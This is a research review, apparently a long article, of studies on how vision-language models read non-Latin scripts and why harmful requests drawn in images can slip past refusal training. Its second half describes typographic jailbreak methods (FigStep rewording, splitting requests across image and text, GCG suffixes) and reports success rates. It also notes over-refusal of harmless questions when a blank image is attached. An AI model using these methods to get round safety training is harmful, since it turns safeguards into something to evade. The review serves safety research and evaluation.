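### The same questions in ten languages

A model may score worse in Thai than in English simply because the Thai test is harder. *Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Song et al., 2025) introduces PM4Bench, which is designed to rule this out by using the same content and layout in every language. It covers English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Russian, Hungarian, Serbian, Czech and Arabic, but no Indian languages.

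One part consists of 1,730 college-level multiple-choice questions per language. The researchers presented each question as typed text with separate pictures, then as a single image containing both the text and the pictures. They also gave five models the images together with the correct text in typed form. The table shows four of these models. Each cell gives the average accuracy, followed by the coefficient of variation (the spread of scores across languages as a percentage of the average).

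| Model | Typed questions | Questions as images | Images plus correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.2% / 1.8% | 78.5% / 2.4% | 80.5% / 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 72.9% / 1.0% | 69.0% / 3.7% | 71.1% / 1.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 65.0% / 2.4% | 61.5% / 6.2% | 67.0% / 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 38.6% / 6.1% | 34.9% / 21.8% | 41.8% / 4.2% |

For the smallest model, moving the text into the image more than tripled the variation between languages, and supplying the correct text removed most of it. The model answered the typed questions about equally well in each language, so most of the extra variation must have come from reading. It was weakest in Arabic and Thai, which also lagged in a separate test where models transcribed text in ever smaller type. That test used meaningless strings of words, so the models couldn't guess from context.

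Gao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on artificial OCR images. Its accuracy on questions shown as images rose from 34.9% to 40.8%, which they take as causal evidence that poor reading had lowered its accuracy. But its accuracy on typed questions rose even more, from 38.6% to 46.8%, which means much of the improvement can't have come from reading text in images. When they rewarded only correct transcription, the model read far better but reasoned less, and its accuracy on the image questions fell to 26.7%. Supplying the correct text gives clearer evidence because it doesn't change the model.

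### One language in three scripts

Punjabi allows the opposite comparison, in which the script changes but the language stays the same. For *Not Truly Multilingual*, Singh, Pawar and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures, each in Gurmukhi, Shahmukhi and Latin letters, and tested ten models on 375 of them. The models received the questions as typed text, so their vision encoders didn't have to read them.

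Accuracy still depended on the script. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly in Gurmukhi and about 87% in each of the other two scripts. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 11 billion parameters, scored 16 points higher in its best script than in its worst. On average, models scored 7.7 points lower in Shahmukhi than in Gurmukhi, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of the ten models.

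The researchers also propose a script consistency rate, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all three scripts. It was 78.1% for GPT-4o and 24.8% for the worst model. These rates can make models seem less consistent than they are, since a model with 60% accuracy in each script would score only 22% if its errors were independent. The actual rates were about ten points higher than independent errors would give.

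When the researchers removed the pictures, GPT-4o scored 74.1% on Punjabi in Gurmukhi and 62.4% in Latin letters. This gap must come from the language side of the model, perhaps because it was trained on less romanised Punjabi or because its tokenizer splits those words awkwardly. If romanised Punjabi appeared in an image, this weakness would add to any weakness in the encoder.

### Did the encoder ever learn the letters?

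CLIP learned to read by matching images to mainly English captions, which rarely required its encoder to tell Bengali letters apart. Newer encoders have had more varied training. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report much better multilingual understanding from an encoder trained on a more diverse mixture of data.

A model that understands more languages may not be able to read more scripts. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) shows that SigLIP 2 and similar models match captions to photographs less well in Bengali, Hindi, Telugu, Swahili and Filipino than in six high-resource languages, including English, Chinese and Korean. Those captions were typed, so the results are little evidence of how well the models read letters in an image. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) used the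 same image encoder for 13 languages and changed only the text side, yet performance still differed between languages.

*Înțelegi Românește?* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of encoders, testing versions of a Romanian VLM built with CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The CLIP version did far better than the other two on OCR and documents, despite SigLIP 2's multilingual training. The researchers suggest that the newer encoders give up fine visual detail in favour of general meaning. However, Romanian uses the Latin alphabet, so CLIP could already read nearly all the letters. The result might be reversed in Bengali, which uses a different script.

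The training method affects how well an encoder preserves letters. In *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026) trained one encoder design in six ways on the same handwriting, then froze each encoder and trained a small network to read letters from its output, without a language model. The network got 5.5% of characters wrong when the encoder had learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, and 14.5% when the encoder had learned by matching images with text using SigLIP's method. All the handwriting was in Latin script.

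An encoder probably doesn't have to learn a new script from scratch. *What Can Low Resource Languages Learn From Each Other?* (2026) compares OCR models specialised in ten Indian scripts. Their lower layers were largely interchangeable, while their higher layers differed from script to script. Basic features such as strokes and curves seem to carry over between scripts, but recognising particular letters requires training on the script itself.

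*IndicVisionBench* (Faraz, Akash and colleagues, 2025) found that PALO, a multilingual VLM with seven billion parameters, could translate English captions into Hindi and Bengali, though poorly. On scanned pages in Indian languages, the open models of its size did worse than GPT-4o, which itself performed poorly. PALO's language model evidently had some ability in Hindi and Bengali, so part of the problem may be visual. This evidence is weaker, because the benchmark had no English pages for comparison and PALO might have done badly on any full page of small print.

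### Are some scripts just harder to see?

Devanagari joins consonants into compound characters and places vowel signs above, below and beside them. Arabic letters connect and change shape depending on their position, and many are distinguished by small dots. These details could disappear when the encoder divides the image into patches and the connector merges the patch vectors.

Stroke density alone can't explain the results. Japanese and Korean characters have many strokes in a small space, yet Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 95% of Japanese sentences and 97% of Korean ones near-perfectly, compared with 89.5% of those in Latin script. In Singh's Devanagari test, shrinking the clean images to less than half their size and enlarging them again raised the same model's error rate only from 1.4% to 1.6%.

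The VLMs in that test tended to make mistakes in compound characters, vowel signs and dots. Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 37 errors in compound characters, but EasyOCR made only three on the same images, so the pixels contained enough information to read these characters.

Arabic print shows something similar. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested five VLMs and two conventional OCR programs on lines from old Arabic books. Kraken, a conventional program trained on similar books, had a median error rate of 3.1%. Tesseract, the conventional program without that training, had 24.6%, and the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B had 11.3%. Joined letters are therefore readable at this resolution, given suitable training. Resolution may still matter for small print, since models did badly on Arabic and Thai in PM4Bench's test of shrinking type.

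### The connector and the language model

If the connector's training images contain only English writing, it may handle the vectors for Bengali letters badly even if the encoder distinguishes them. Gao and colleagues cite *Centurio*, a 2025 study of training data in 43 languages, which found that non-English OCR data was critical both in pretraining and in later training to follow instructions. The finding doesn't show whether the data helped by improving the connector or another part of the model.

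Kargaran and colleagues argue that OCR depends on the language model's pretraining as much as on visual recognition. Their evidence is that accuracy broadly follows how common a script is on the web. This can't separate the two causes, because a script that is rare in web text is probably also rare in captions and OCR training images, so every part of the model will have had little training on it.

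Their own tables also contain large exceptions. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 transcribed 81% of Tibetan sentences near-perfectly but only 1% of those in Devanagari, a much more common script. Gemini managed 82% in Odia and none in Thaana, the script of the Maldives, while dots.ocr managed none in Odia and 69% in Thaana. These differences probably reflect the OCR data each developer used.

Two of the benchmark's models, LightOnOCR-2 and Qwen3-VL-8B, have related language models. According to *LightOnOCR* (2026), LightOnOCR combines a vision encoder from Mistral with a language model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. LightOnOCR-2 transcribed 26% of the Chinese sentences near-perfectly, against 78% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but it did better in Tamil (29% against 7%) and Georgian (36% against 17%). It is also much smaller and had different OCR training, so the vision encoder may not explain all of these differences,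 but the Chinese result does show that a language model's fluency in Chinese isn't enough for the whole system to read Chinese well.

The language model still does part of the reading. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) traces transcription in two generations of Qwen models to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a sequence. Many of these heads also copy typed text. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) reports that suppressing the internal signals that carry text from images lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on questions about writing in video by as much as 70 points. Suppression had the greatest effect halfway through the language model in Qwen3-VL-4B and at the second layer in an InternVL model.

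The language model may also fill in text that the encoder misreads. Karamolegkou and colleagues scrambled letters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text and asked for exact transcriptions. The VLMs' error rates rose by 13 to 42 points in Greek and by 11 to 26 in Arabic, while those of the conventional programs rose by six at most. The VLMs may have been correcting the scrambled words into real ones, or they may just be worse at transcribing unfamiliar sequences of letters. If they were correcting the words, a model that is strong in a language can appear to read its script better than its encoder does.

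For images of text in rarer scripts (Khmer, Ethiopic and Sinhala), GPT-4.1 always answered in the right script but transcribed at most 1% of the sentences near-perfectly. The encoder evidently passed on enough to identify the script, and the language model could produce its characters. It is unclear whether the finer differences between letters never reached the language model or it couldn't use them.

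### How to separate the causes

A quick first test is to type a sentence in the script and ask the model to copy it. A model that can't copy typed Khmer won't transcribe Khmer from an image, however good its vision encoder is.

If copying works, researchers can freeze the encoder and train a small network to identify letters from its output, as Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza did for handwriting. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes a simpler test on CLIP, in which a linear classifier identified with over 99% accuracy which of 100 English labels was written on a photograph. Running the same test on Bengali words, with Latin ones for comparison, would show whether the encoder can tell the words in each script apart. Repeating it on the connector's output would show whether the connector preserves that information. If it does and the model still can't transcribe the words, the problem is probably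 in the language model.

Such a test can overstate how well the encoder reads Bengali, because the small network learns from Bengali examples and may do some of the recognition itself. Running the test on an untrained encoder of the same design would show how much the small network contributes.

A more direct way to test whether caption language affects which scripts a VLM can read is to train two otherwise identical encoders, one on English captions and one on multilingual captions. Comparing the resulting VLMs on Latin, Arabic, Devanagari and Bengali text would isolate the effect of the captions, provided that the language model and all later training stay the same. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP 2 would not isolate it, because the two also differ in training method.

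Substitution errors, in which a model writes letters from the wrong script, need to be tested separately. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared how likely a model was to write each token with and without the image. In all three models they examined, the image strongly influenced the choice to write Latin letters in place of Greek ones, so the models were confusing shapes rather than ignoring the page. This is unsurprising because Greek and Latin share many letter shapes. Nobody has yet reported the same measurement for a model that writes Devanagari when shown Gujarati.

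## Why a model may answer in an image what it would refuse as text

A model that can read a harmful request in an image may answer it even though it would refuse the same request typed. The usual explanation is that developers mostly use typed requests to train the language model to refuse, and a request in an image reaches the language model as different vectors. The connector has been trained to produce vectors that help the model describe pictures and answer questions, but those vectors may not trigger a refusal.

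Input filters that check only the typed prompt also miss text in images. Developers can fix this by running OCR on images and filtering the transcript, but that doesn't change how the model itself behaves. Most of the experiments below test models without filters, or through services with the filters turned off.

### The early evidence

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known attack of this kind. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 500 questions on ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restrict, from illegal activity to professional advice. The attack rewords each question as a task, puts that text in an image, and pairs the image with a harmless typed prompt to complete it. The researchers read the answers themselves and counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts produced prohibited content. Across six open models, the average success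 rate was 44.8% for the original typed questions and 82.5% for FigStep.

This comparison both rewords the request and moves it into an image. A smaller test with 50 questions separates the two changes.

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 13B | MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Reworded task, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Original question, in an image | 0% | 26% | 4% |
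| Reworded task, in an image (FigStep) | 92% | 90% | 82% |

For LLaVA, rewording added 28 points and moving the reworded task into an image added another 32. For MiniGPT-4, rewording added 12 points and the image another 60. Even in 2023, putting the original question in an image without rewording it helped the attacker little, and LLaVA answered none of those questions.

CogVLM also inflates the average effect. It gave harmful answers to only 8.2% of the 500 typed questions, mostly because it misunderstood them. It often replied that the image didn't contain the information, although there was no image. Without CogVLM, the average increase falls from 38 points to 29.

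To find out why the attack worked, Gong and colleagues compared the vectors in the language model's last layer for harmful questions and for harmless ones on the same topics. They used t-SNE, which reduces vectors with thousands of dimensions to points on a two-dimensional map and tends to keep similar vectors close together. For LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when given as text but overlapped when given as images. The researchers concluded that training had aligned the image vectors with the language model in meaning but not in safety. The reworded tasks also formed separate groups when given as text, so the rewording can't explain the overlap. However, a two-dimensional map can lose differences that the model uses, and CogVLM's groups overlapped in every format.

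*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) moved less of the request into the image, only the phrase that named the harmful thing or activity. The typed prompt asked the model what to do with it. The benchmark has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Putting the phrase in the image raised the average success rate on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 41.0% to 71.5%, an increase of 30.5 points. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the increase was 27.6 points. The paper's text gives 28.3, but in its table that figure is for images that combine the phrase with a generated picture. Most of the increase came from the words, since generated pictures without them added only 4.4 points on the smaller model and 0.6 on the larger one.

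These averages understate the effect on clearly harmful requests. Five of the scenarios concern politics, government decisions and legal, financial or health advice, where even ordinary advice without a disclaimer could count as unsafe. The smaller LLaVA already gave an "unsafe" answer to between 79% and 95% of typed questions in these five. In the other eight scenarios, its average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11% to 55%.

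Many jailbreaks surround a harmful request with text that tells the model to ignore its rules. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models with both parts in the image, with only the surrounding text in the image, and with only the harmful request in the image. Most models refused far less often when the image contained the harmful request than when it contained the surrounding text. With only the harmful request in the image, more than half of the models gave harmful answers over 20% of the time, but GPT-4V, Claude 3 and MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 kept refusing. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers chose shorter texts when the surrounding text had to go in the image.

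*MultiTrust* also suggests that learning to handle images can weaken refusal. MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 both use versions of Llama 2, but only mPLUG-Owl2's developers trained the language model further. In these tests, MiniGPT-4 refused 79.5% of requests and gave harmful answers to 1.5%, while mPLUG-Owl2 refused 14.5% and gave harmful answers to 34.5%. The two models differ in other ways too, so the extra training may not explain the whole difference.

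FigStep succeeded on 82.6% of questions with the same combination of MiniGPT-4 and Llama 2. The two studies used different questions, wording, numbers of attempts and scoring methods, which evidently affect the success rate strongly. A single success rate is therefore a poor measure of a model's general vulnerability to text in images.

### Four newer models with negative gaps

*Reading Between the Pixels* compares complete requests typed as text with the same requests drawn in an image. The researchers, from the networking company Cisco, tested 1,000 prompts at twelve type sizes, with the commercial services' filters off. The table shows the attack success rate for typed prompts, for images with the smallest type (6 pixels) and for images with the type size at which each model was most vulnerable.

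| Model | Typed | Image, smallest type | Image, most vulnerable size | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 0.3% | 7.7% | −27.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 1.2% | 21.6% | −25.0 points |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 75.5% | −9.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 23.9% | 48.2% | −0.7 points |

The gap is negative for all four models, so the attacks succeeded less often as images, even though using the best of twelve sizes favours the images. The success rate on Qwen3-VL averaged about 45% over sizes of 10 pixels and above, which would make its gap about −4 points. When the researchers retested Qwen3-VL's best size as a baseline for another experiment, the success rate was 43.4% instead of 48.2%, so differences of a few points may be noise.

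Attack success rose steeply as the type grew from the smallest size to about 10 or 12 pixels, then levelled off. Attacks in the smallest type probably failed more often because the models couldn't read it. The same models gave more harmful answers once the letters were legible.

The choice of prompts explains part of the negative gaps. All the prompts already contained jailbreaks designed for typed text. To 229 of them, a program called GCG had added a string of odd characters, optimised as typed tokens to make a model comply. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 76.4% of these prompts when they were typed and 4.9% when they were drawn as images. This difference accounts for more than half of its modality gap. The strings may stop working when they are drawn.

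This doesn't explain the whole gap for Claude. Jailbreaks in ordinary language also worked about half as often against it in images, with their success rate falling from 42.8% to 21.0%. Against GPT-4o, another set of ordinary-language prompts still worked 38.4% of the time in images, compared with 71.2% when typed. The study shows that drawing an existing text jailbreak in an image often weakens it. It doesn't test requests designed for images from the start, as in FigStep.

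### What embedding distance measures

The Cisco researchers also asked whether images work better when their vectors resemble those of the typed prompt. They used two separate embedding models, which represent both images and text as vectors, instead of the vision encoders inside the four VLMs. For an image vector *u* and a text vector *v*, both scaled to length 1, the distance is:

$$d = \lVert u-v \rVert = \sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$$

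With the embedding model JinaCLIP, the average distance between the vectors fell from 1.265 at the smallest type size to 1.090 at the largest. This corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors, from 0.20 to 0.41.

Across the twelve sizes, the correlation between distance and attack success ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 with JinaCLIP, depending on the VLM, and from −0.81 to −0.93 with the other embedding model. All eight correlations were also negative across ten altered versions of the images, with changes such as rotation, blur and lower contrast, although one was not statistically significant.

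These correlations are weaker evidence than they sound. Each correlation across type sizes uses only twelve points, and the very small sizes have both large distances and few successes. From 12 pixels upwards, the JinaCLIP distance continued to shrink, but the attacks' success rate against GPT-4o did not rise. Distance also doesn't explain which kinds of jailbreak work. One set of prompts had the smallest average distance but never succeeded as images against GPT-4o. Distance seems mainly to measure whether a model can read the image, which is a poor guide to whether it will refuse.

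### Attaching any image can change refusals

Image prompts also differ from typed prompts in having an image attached. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this difference in *The Uncontrolled Variable* by attaching a blank picture to typed prompts. They used harmless questions about sensitive topics, such as privacy or violence, which models sometimes mistake for harmful ones.

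The blank picture raised the refusal rate on these questions from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. Attaching the picture to clearly neutral instructions made little difference for three of the four models. The picture therefore made models more likely to refuse questions that already seemed risky, rather than more cautious in general.

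A hidden filter on the commercial services can't fully explain the increase in refusals, because the open model Qwen3-VL-8B showed a similar increase when the researchers ran it themselves. Longer input didn't explain it either. Qwen refused 54% of the typed prompts without padding and between 47% and 54% when the researchers padded them with neutral sentences. Blank pictures that used about as many tokens as the padding raised the refusal rate to between 73% and 86%.

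On harmful prompts, attaching a blank image lowered attack success by 5 to 18 points, although on two open models attaching an image raised it. A negative modality gap may therefore arise partly because models react to the attachment itself, not because they recognize harm better in images. The drop from a blank image is smaller than the gaps that *Reading Between the Pixels* reports for GPT-4o and Claude, but the studies used different versions of those models. A fairer comparison would attach a blank image to the typed prompt, much as Malik and colleagues do in their multilingual tests.

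### Recent open models usually refuse in both forms

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 472 harmful requests, each typed alone, typed with a blank image as a control, and drawn in an image with a neutral typed prompt. The table shows refusal rates for seven of the models.

| Model | Typed | Typed, with blank image | Drawn in an image |
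|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 61.7% |

Across all ten models, the refusal rate averaged only about five points lower for requests drawn in an image than for typed ones, whether or not a blank image accompanied the typed request, but the models differed widely. GLM-4.1V refused much less often when the request was in an image, while Gemma-4 refused slightly more often. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate was 13 points lower for drawn requests than for typed text alone, and 23 points lower than for typed text with a blank image.

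The researchers selected requests that models reliably refuse when typed, so the results may not apply to subtler requests. Their judge also had to label every answer as either refusal or compliance. An irrelevant, harmless answer could therefore count as compliance.

Another part of the experiment shows that these models often detect harmful words in an image without being asked about them. When shown the same images, models refused 11% to 60% of harmless, unrelated typed questions, compared with 1% to 6% without an image. These refusals are mistakes from the user's point of view, but they suggest that drawn words can trigger refusal.

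Human testers got similarly mixed results. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 testers wrote 363 adversarial prompts, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. The text-only prompts produced slightly more harmful answers overall, though Qwen VL Plus was more vulnerable to the prompts with images. The choice of model made a much larger difference, with about 62% of Pixtral 12B's answers harmful, compared with 11% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Only 89 of the 363 image prompts put text in the image, while 211 combined harmful typed text with a harmless picture. The study is therefore weaker evidence about typographic jailbreaks than about image prompts in general.

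### Does better reading make a model safer?

A model that reads well is more likely both to recognise a harmful request and to carry it out. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) argue in *Seeing the Threat* that strong OCR substantially improves resistance. They divided answers to FigStep and three other attacks into refusals, failures to follow the request, and successful attacks, instead of taking the common shortcut of counting every non-refusal as a success.

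| Model | Outright refusal | Failure to follow the request | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 50% | 2% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18% | 0% | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 8% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 6% | 84% | 4% |

The table shows their FigStep results, excluding partial and softer refusals. InternVL's results support their argument, but Qwen2.5-VL's don't. Both models accurately transcribed the text in images, yet Qwen2.5-VL complied more often than LLaVA, which couldn't transcribe it. Evidently, reading the text well gives a model a chance to refuse but doesn't ensure that it will.

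Llama complied least often, but its 84% failure rate doesn't show good judgement. It often declined by saying it couldn't identify people, even when the images contained only words. Ren and colleagues count this as a failure to understand, but a judge that checked only for phrases such as "I cannot" would count it as a refusal. Depending on the scoring, Llama could therefore appear strongly safe, or safe only because it failed to understand.

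### Where the refusal signal weakens

Studies of models' internal vectors help explain why some image attacks work and others don't. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept text, images, audio and video. It converted 520 harmful instructions into several formats, including one that put the whole instruction in an image and one that split it between an image and a typed prompt.

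Splitting an instruction between text and another format lowered refusal rates more than drawing the whole instruction as an image. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of complete instructions, whether they were typed or drawn, but only about 75% of split ones. MiniCPM-o 2.6's refusal rate fell to about 50% when instructions were split.

The researchers then looked for a "refusal vector" inside Qwen2.5-Omni. At each layer *l* of the language model, they averaged the internal vectors *h* for harmful typed requests and for harmless ones, and took the difference:

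$$v_l = \bar{h}_l^{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_l^{\text{harmless}}$$

They measured how far a new request *x* lies along this direction:

$$p_l(x) = \frac{\left(h_l(x)-\bar{h}_l^{\text{harmless}}\right)\cdot v_l}{\lVert v_l\rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 corresponds to the average harmless typed request and 1 to the average harmful one. Complete instructions in an image stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. A refusal vector calculated from these images instead of typed text pointed in almost the same direction as the typed-text vector (a cosine similarity of 0.94) and was 95% as long.

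For split instructions, by contrast, the score rose to about 0.95 by layer 12, dropped sharply, and recovered only to about 0.7. Across the combinations measured, the refusal vector was 45% to 72% as long as it was for typed text. This shortening explained 88% of the variation in how much the signal weakened, and the change in direction explained about 10%. The model still represented a difference between harmful and harmless requests, but a smaller one.

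This could reconcile some of the conflicting results above. MM-SafetyBench split its requests and found large increases in attack success, while *Reading Between the Pixels* kept its requests complete and found none. FigStep is harder to reconcile, since it put the complete request in the image and still succeeded. But it targeted early models, which mostly inherited their safety training from a text-only language model.

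Wang and colleagues attribute the weakening of the refusal signal to the interaction between formats. Their test doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a model may struggle to recognise harm whenever it has to assemble a request from separate parts. They could check this by splitting the same instructions into two typed passages. If the signal weakened just as much, the image would not be the cause.

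Li and colleagues looked for individual neurons involved in refusal. They found neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it answered. They then replaced each neuron's activity with its average on harmless requests and checked whether the model became less likely to begin its answer with a refusal. Since other neurons can compensate for a disabled one, they repeated the search twice after disabling the neurons they had already found.

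The search using typed text found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, about one in ten thousand. Disabling them lowered refusals of harmful typed requests by 43 points on average across several kinds of accompanying image. The same search using harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect on new pictures. Disabling the text neurons lowered refusals of harmful pictures by 20 points on average, even when the typed prompt was neutral.

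The researchers infer that harmful words in an image trigger refusal through the route that models learned from typed text. This fits the finding that models usually refused drawn words much more often than AI-generated harmful pictures with the same neutral prompt. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 89% of the drawn requests and 58% of the pictures. However, their main neutral-prompt test of disabling neurons used these pictures rather than drawn words, so it doesn't directly confirm the route for text in images. In some models, disabling the neurons removed standard refusal phrases more than it changed the decision to refuse.

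### Three ways to miss a harmful request

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request in an image may have failed to read the words, read them without recognising the harm, or recognised the harm and complied anyway. If a model can't read a request at all, it can't tailor an answer to it, so failed reading explains low attack success better than high attack success. MM-SafetyBench (2023) reported that IDEFICS appeared safe because its answers were irrelevant, while LLaVA-1.5 understood more and rarely refused.

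A model may pick up the meaning of a request in an image even when it can't transcribe it. Ren and colleagues took the vectors that LLaVA produced from an image of a request and found the closest words in its language model's vocabulary. The matches included "illegal", "organ" and "method", even though LLaVA couldn't transcribe the text correctly. This was only one illustrative image, but it suggests how a model with poor OCR can still give a relevant harmful answer.

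The overlapping groups in FigStep support the idea that models read some requests without recognising the harm. The results for split instructions are more ambiguous. Their refusal signal in the middle layers was nearly as strong as for typed instructions, which suggests that the model recognised the harm before the signal faded. But the refusal vector comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it can't fully separate recognising harm from preparing to refuse.

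*MultiTrust* offers some evidence that models can recognise harm and still comply. When asked about the risks of objects in photographs, such as alcohol or knives, mPLUG-Owl2 answered correctly 81% of the time, compared with 43% for MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2. Yet it refused far fewer harmful requests in images than MiniGPT-4 did. *V-DEAL* (2026) similarly concludes that models give unsafe answers about harmful videos mostly because the risk they recognise produces too weak a refusal signal. Those videos showed harmful scenes rather than written requests, so the finding is only indirect evidence about typographic attacks.

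A typed reminder to refuse harmful requests can also show whether a model can recognise harm. When Liu and colleagues added one to the prompts in a smaller version of MM-SafetyBench, the success rate of attacks on LLaVA fell from 77% to 16%. LLaVA could evidently recognise harm in many of the requests it had previously answered, though this evidence would be weaker if the reminder also made it refuse harmless requests.

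The relative importance of these explanations may have changed in the newest models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most recent commercial model for which these studies directly compare typed and drawn requests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models that probably read images better, but the results for Qwen2.5-VL show why better reading alone wouldn't determine whether they refuse.

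Researchers could separate the explanations more directly by giving a model the same image in three fresh conversations. In the first, they would ask it to transcribe the words. In the second, they would ask whether the request is harmful, and in the third, they would let it respond normally. If the model transcribes the request correctly but calls it harmless, it has failed to recognize the harm. If it calls the request harmful but complies in the third conversation, recognizing harm isn't enough to trigger refusal. Asking about harm may make the model more likely to detect it, so researchers could also measure the model's refusal signal during the normal response as a check.

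## Harmful text in non-Latin scripts brings few unsafe answers and few refusals

Most typographic jailbreak tests use English. Malik and colleagues repeated one of the best known, MM-SafetyBench, in twelve languages. Two of the three models they tested often gave unsafe answers when the harmful words in an image were in English. When the words were in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu, one of those two gave almost no unsafe answers but also hardly ever refused. Malik and colleagues conclude that this is safety-by-failure, meaning that the model avoided unsafe answers because it failed at the task.

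### How the test works

The researchers presented each of MM-SafetyBench's 1,680 questions in three ways. In the typed version, the prompt contains the whole harmful request and the image is plain black. In the typographic version, the image shows the harmful phrase in the language's own script, and a harmless typed prompt tells the model to follow or describe the writing. The third version puts the same words over an AI-generated picture. Across twelve languages, this makes 60,480 image-prompt pairs.

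Bad translations or badly drawn letters could also lower the rate of unsafe answers, so the researchers checked for both. Five language models translated the English text, two models translated these versions back into English, and a further automatic check was used to detect changes in meaning. Native or proficient speakers chose the final translation. The researchers also inspected the images for broken or cut-off characters and for text running in the wrong direction, a particular risk in Arabic and Urdu. People should therefore be able to read the images.

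Two of the models, PALO and Parrot, follow the LLaVA design, with OpenAI's CLIP as the vision encoder and a language model of about seven billion parameters. *PALO* (2024) describes a model for ten languages, which *Parameter Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision Language Models* (2025) lists as English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Arabic. *Parrot* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers English, Chinese, Portuguese, Arabic, Turkish and Russian. Malik and colleagues tested each of these models only in the languages it covers, so PALO has no Turkish results and Parrot has none in French or Spanish.

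Both models gained their multilingual ability late in training, from examples of following instructions about pictures. To train Parrot, Sun and colleagues used nearly 10,000 image-text examples per language and never updated its CLIP encoder, so the encoder can't read any letters that CLIP couldn't already read. The third model, Qwen3-VL, is built on a language model that is strong in many languages, and its developers used multilingual images and text at several stages of training.

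### Typed requests

PALO and Parrot gave unsafe answers to 24–33% of typed requests in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. PALO's rate fell to 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, and Parrot's fell to 11% in Turkish. The models also rarely refused requests in these weaker languages, so refusals don't explain the lower rates.

One of the paper's examples is a question about tax evasion. The model refused in English and gave advice in Russian. In Hindi it described a black dog that wasn't in the picture and explained how to catch it. In Urdu it kept repeating that the picture contained a large black image, and in Bengali it kept repeating a phrase about a dark and grey picture. The Russian answer is an ordinary failure of safety training, since the model understood the request and complied. The Hindi, Urdu and Bengali answers are harmless only because they have nothing to do with taxes.

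In an Arabic example, the model failed at a later stage. Asked about breaking into a bank account, it offered some tips before repeating the same two words over and over. It had understood enough to start complying but couldn't write a useful answer. The judge counts repetitive text as safe, so replies like this lower the unsafe rate even though the model didn't refuse.

Qwen3-VL had the opposite pattern. It gave unsafe answers least often in English (3%) and most often in Hindi (13%) and Bengali (16%). Malik and colleagues infer that it understands requests in all these languages but has weaker safety training outside English.

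Translation can also raise or lower the rate of unsafe answers from text-only models. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the open model Olmo's unsafe rate on one benchmark rose from 0% in English to 13.7% after translation, whereas Llama was most vulnerable in English. A higher unsafe rate in English therefore doesn't prove that a model fails to understand other languages. Its refusals and the content of its replies are better evidence of what it understands.

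### Requests in images

Across the combinations of question language and image language, unsafe rates were highest with English words in the image, reaching 35% for PALO and 39% for Parrot. PALO's rate fell to 0–4% when the words were in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu. Both models had refusal rates near zero when the image used what the paper calls "non-English scripts". The contrast between English and other languages also appeared when the words were laid over generated pictures.

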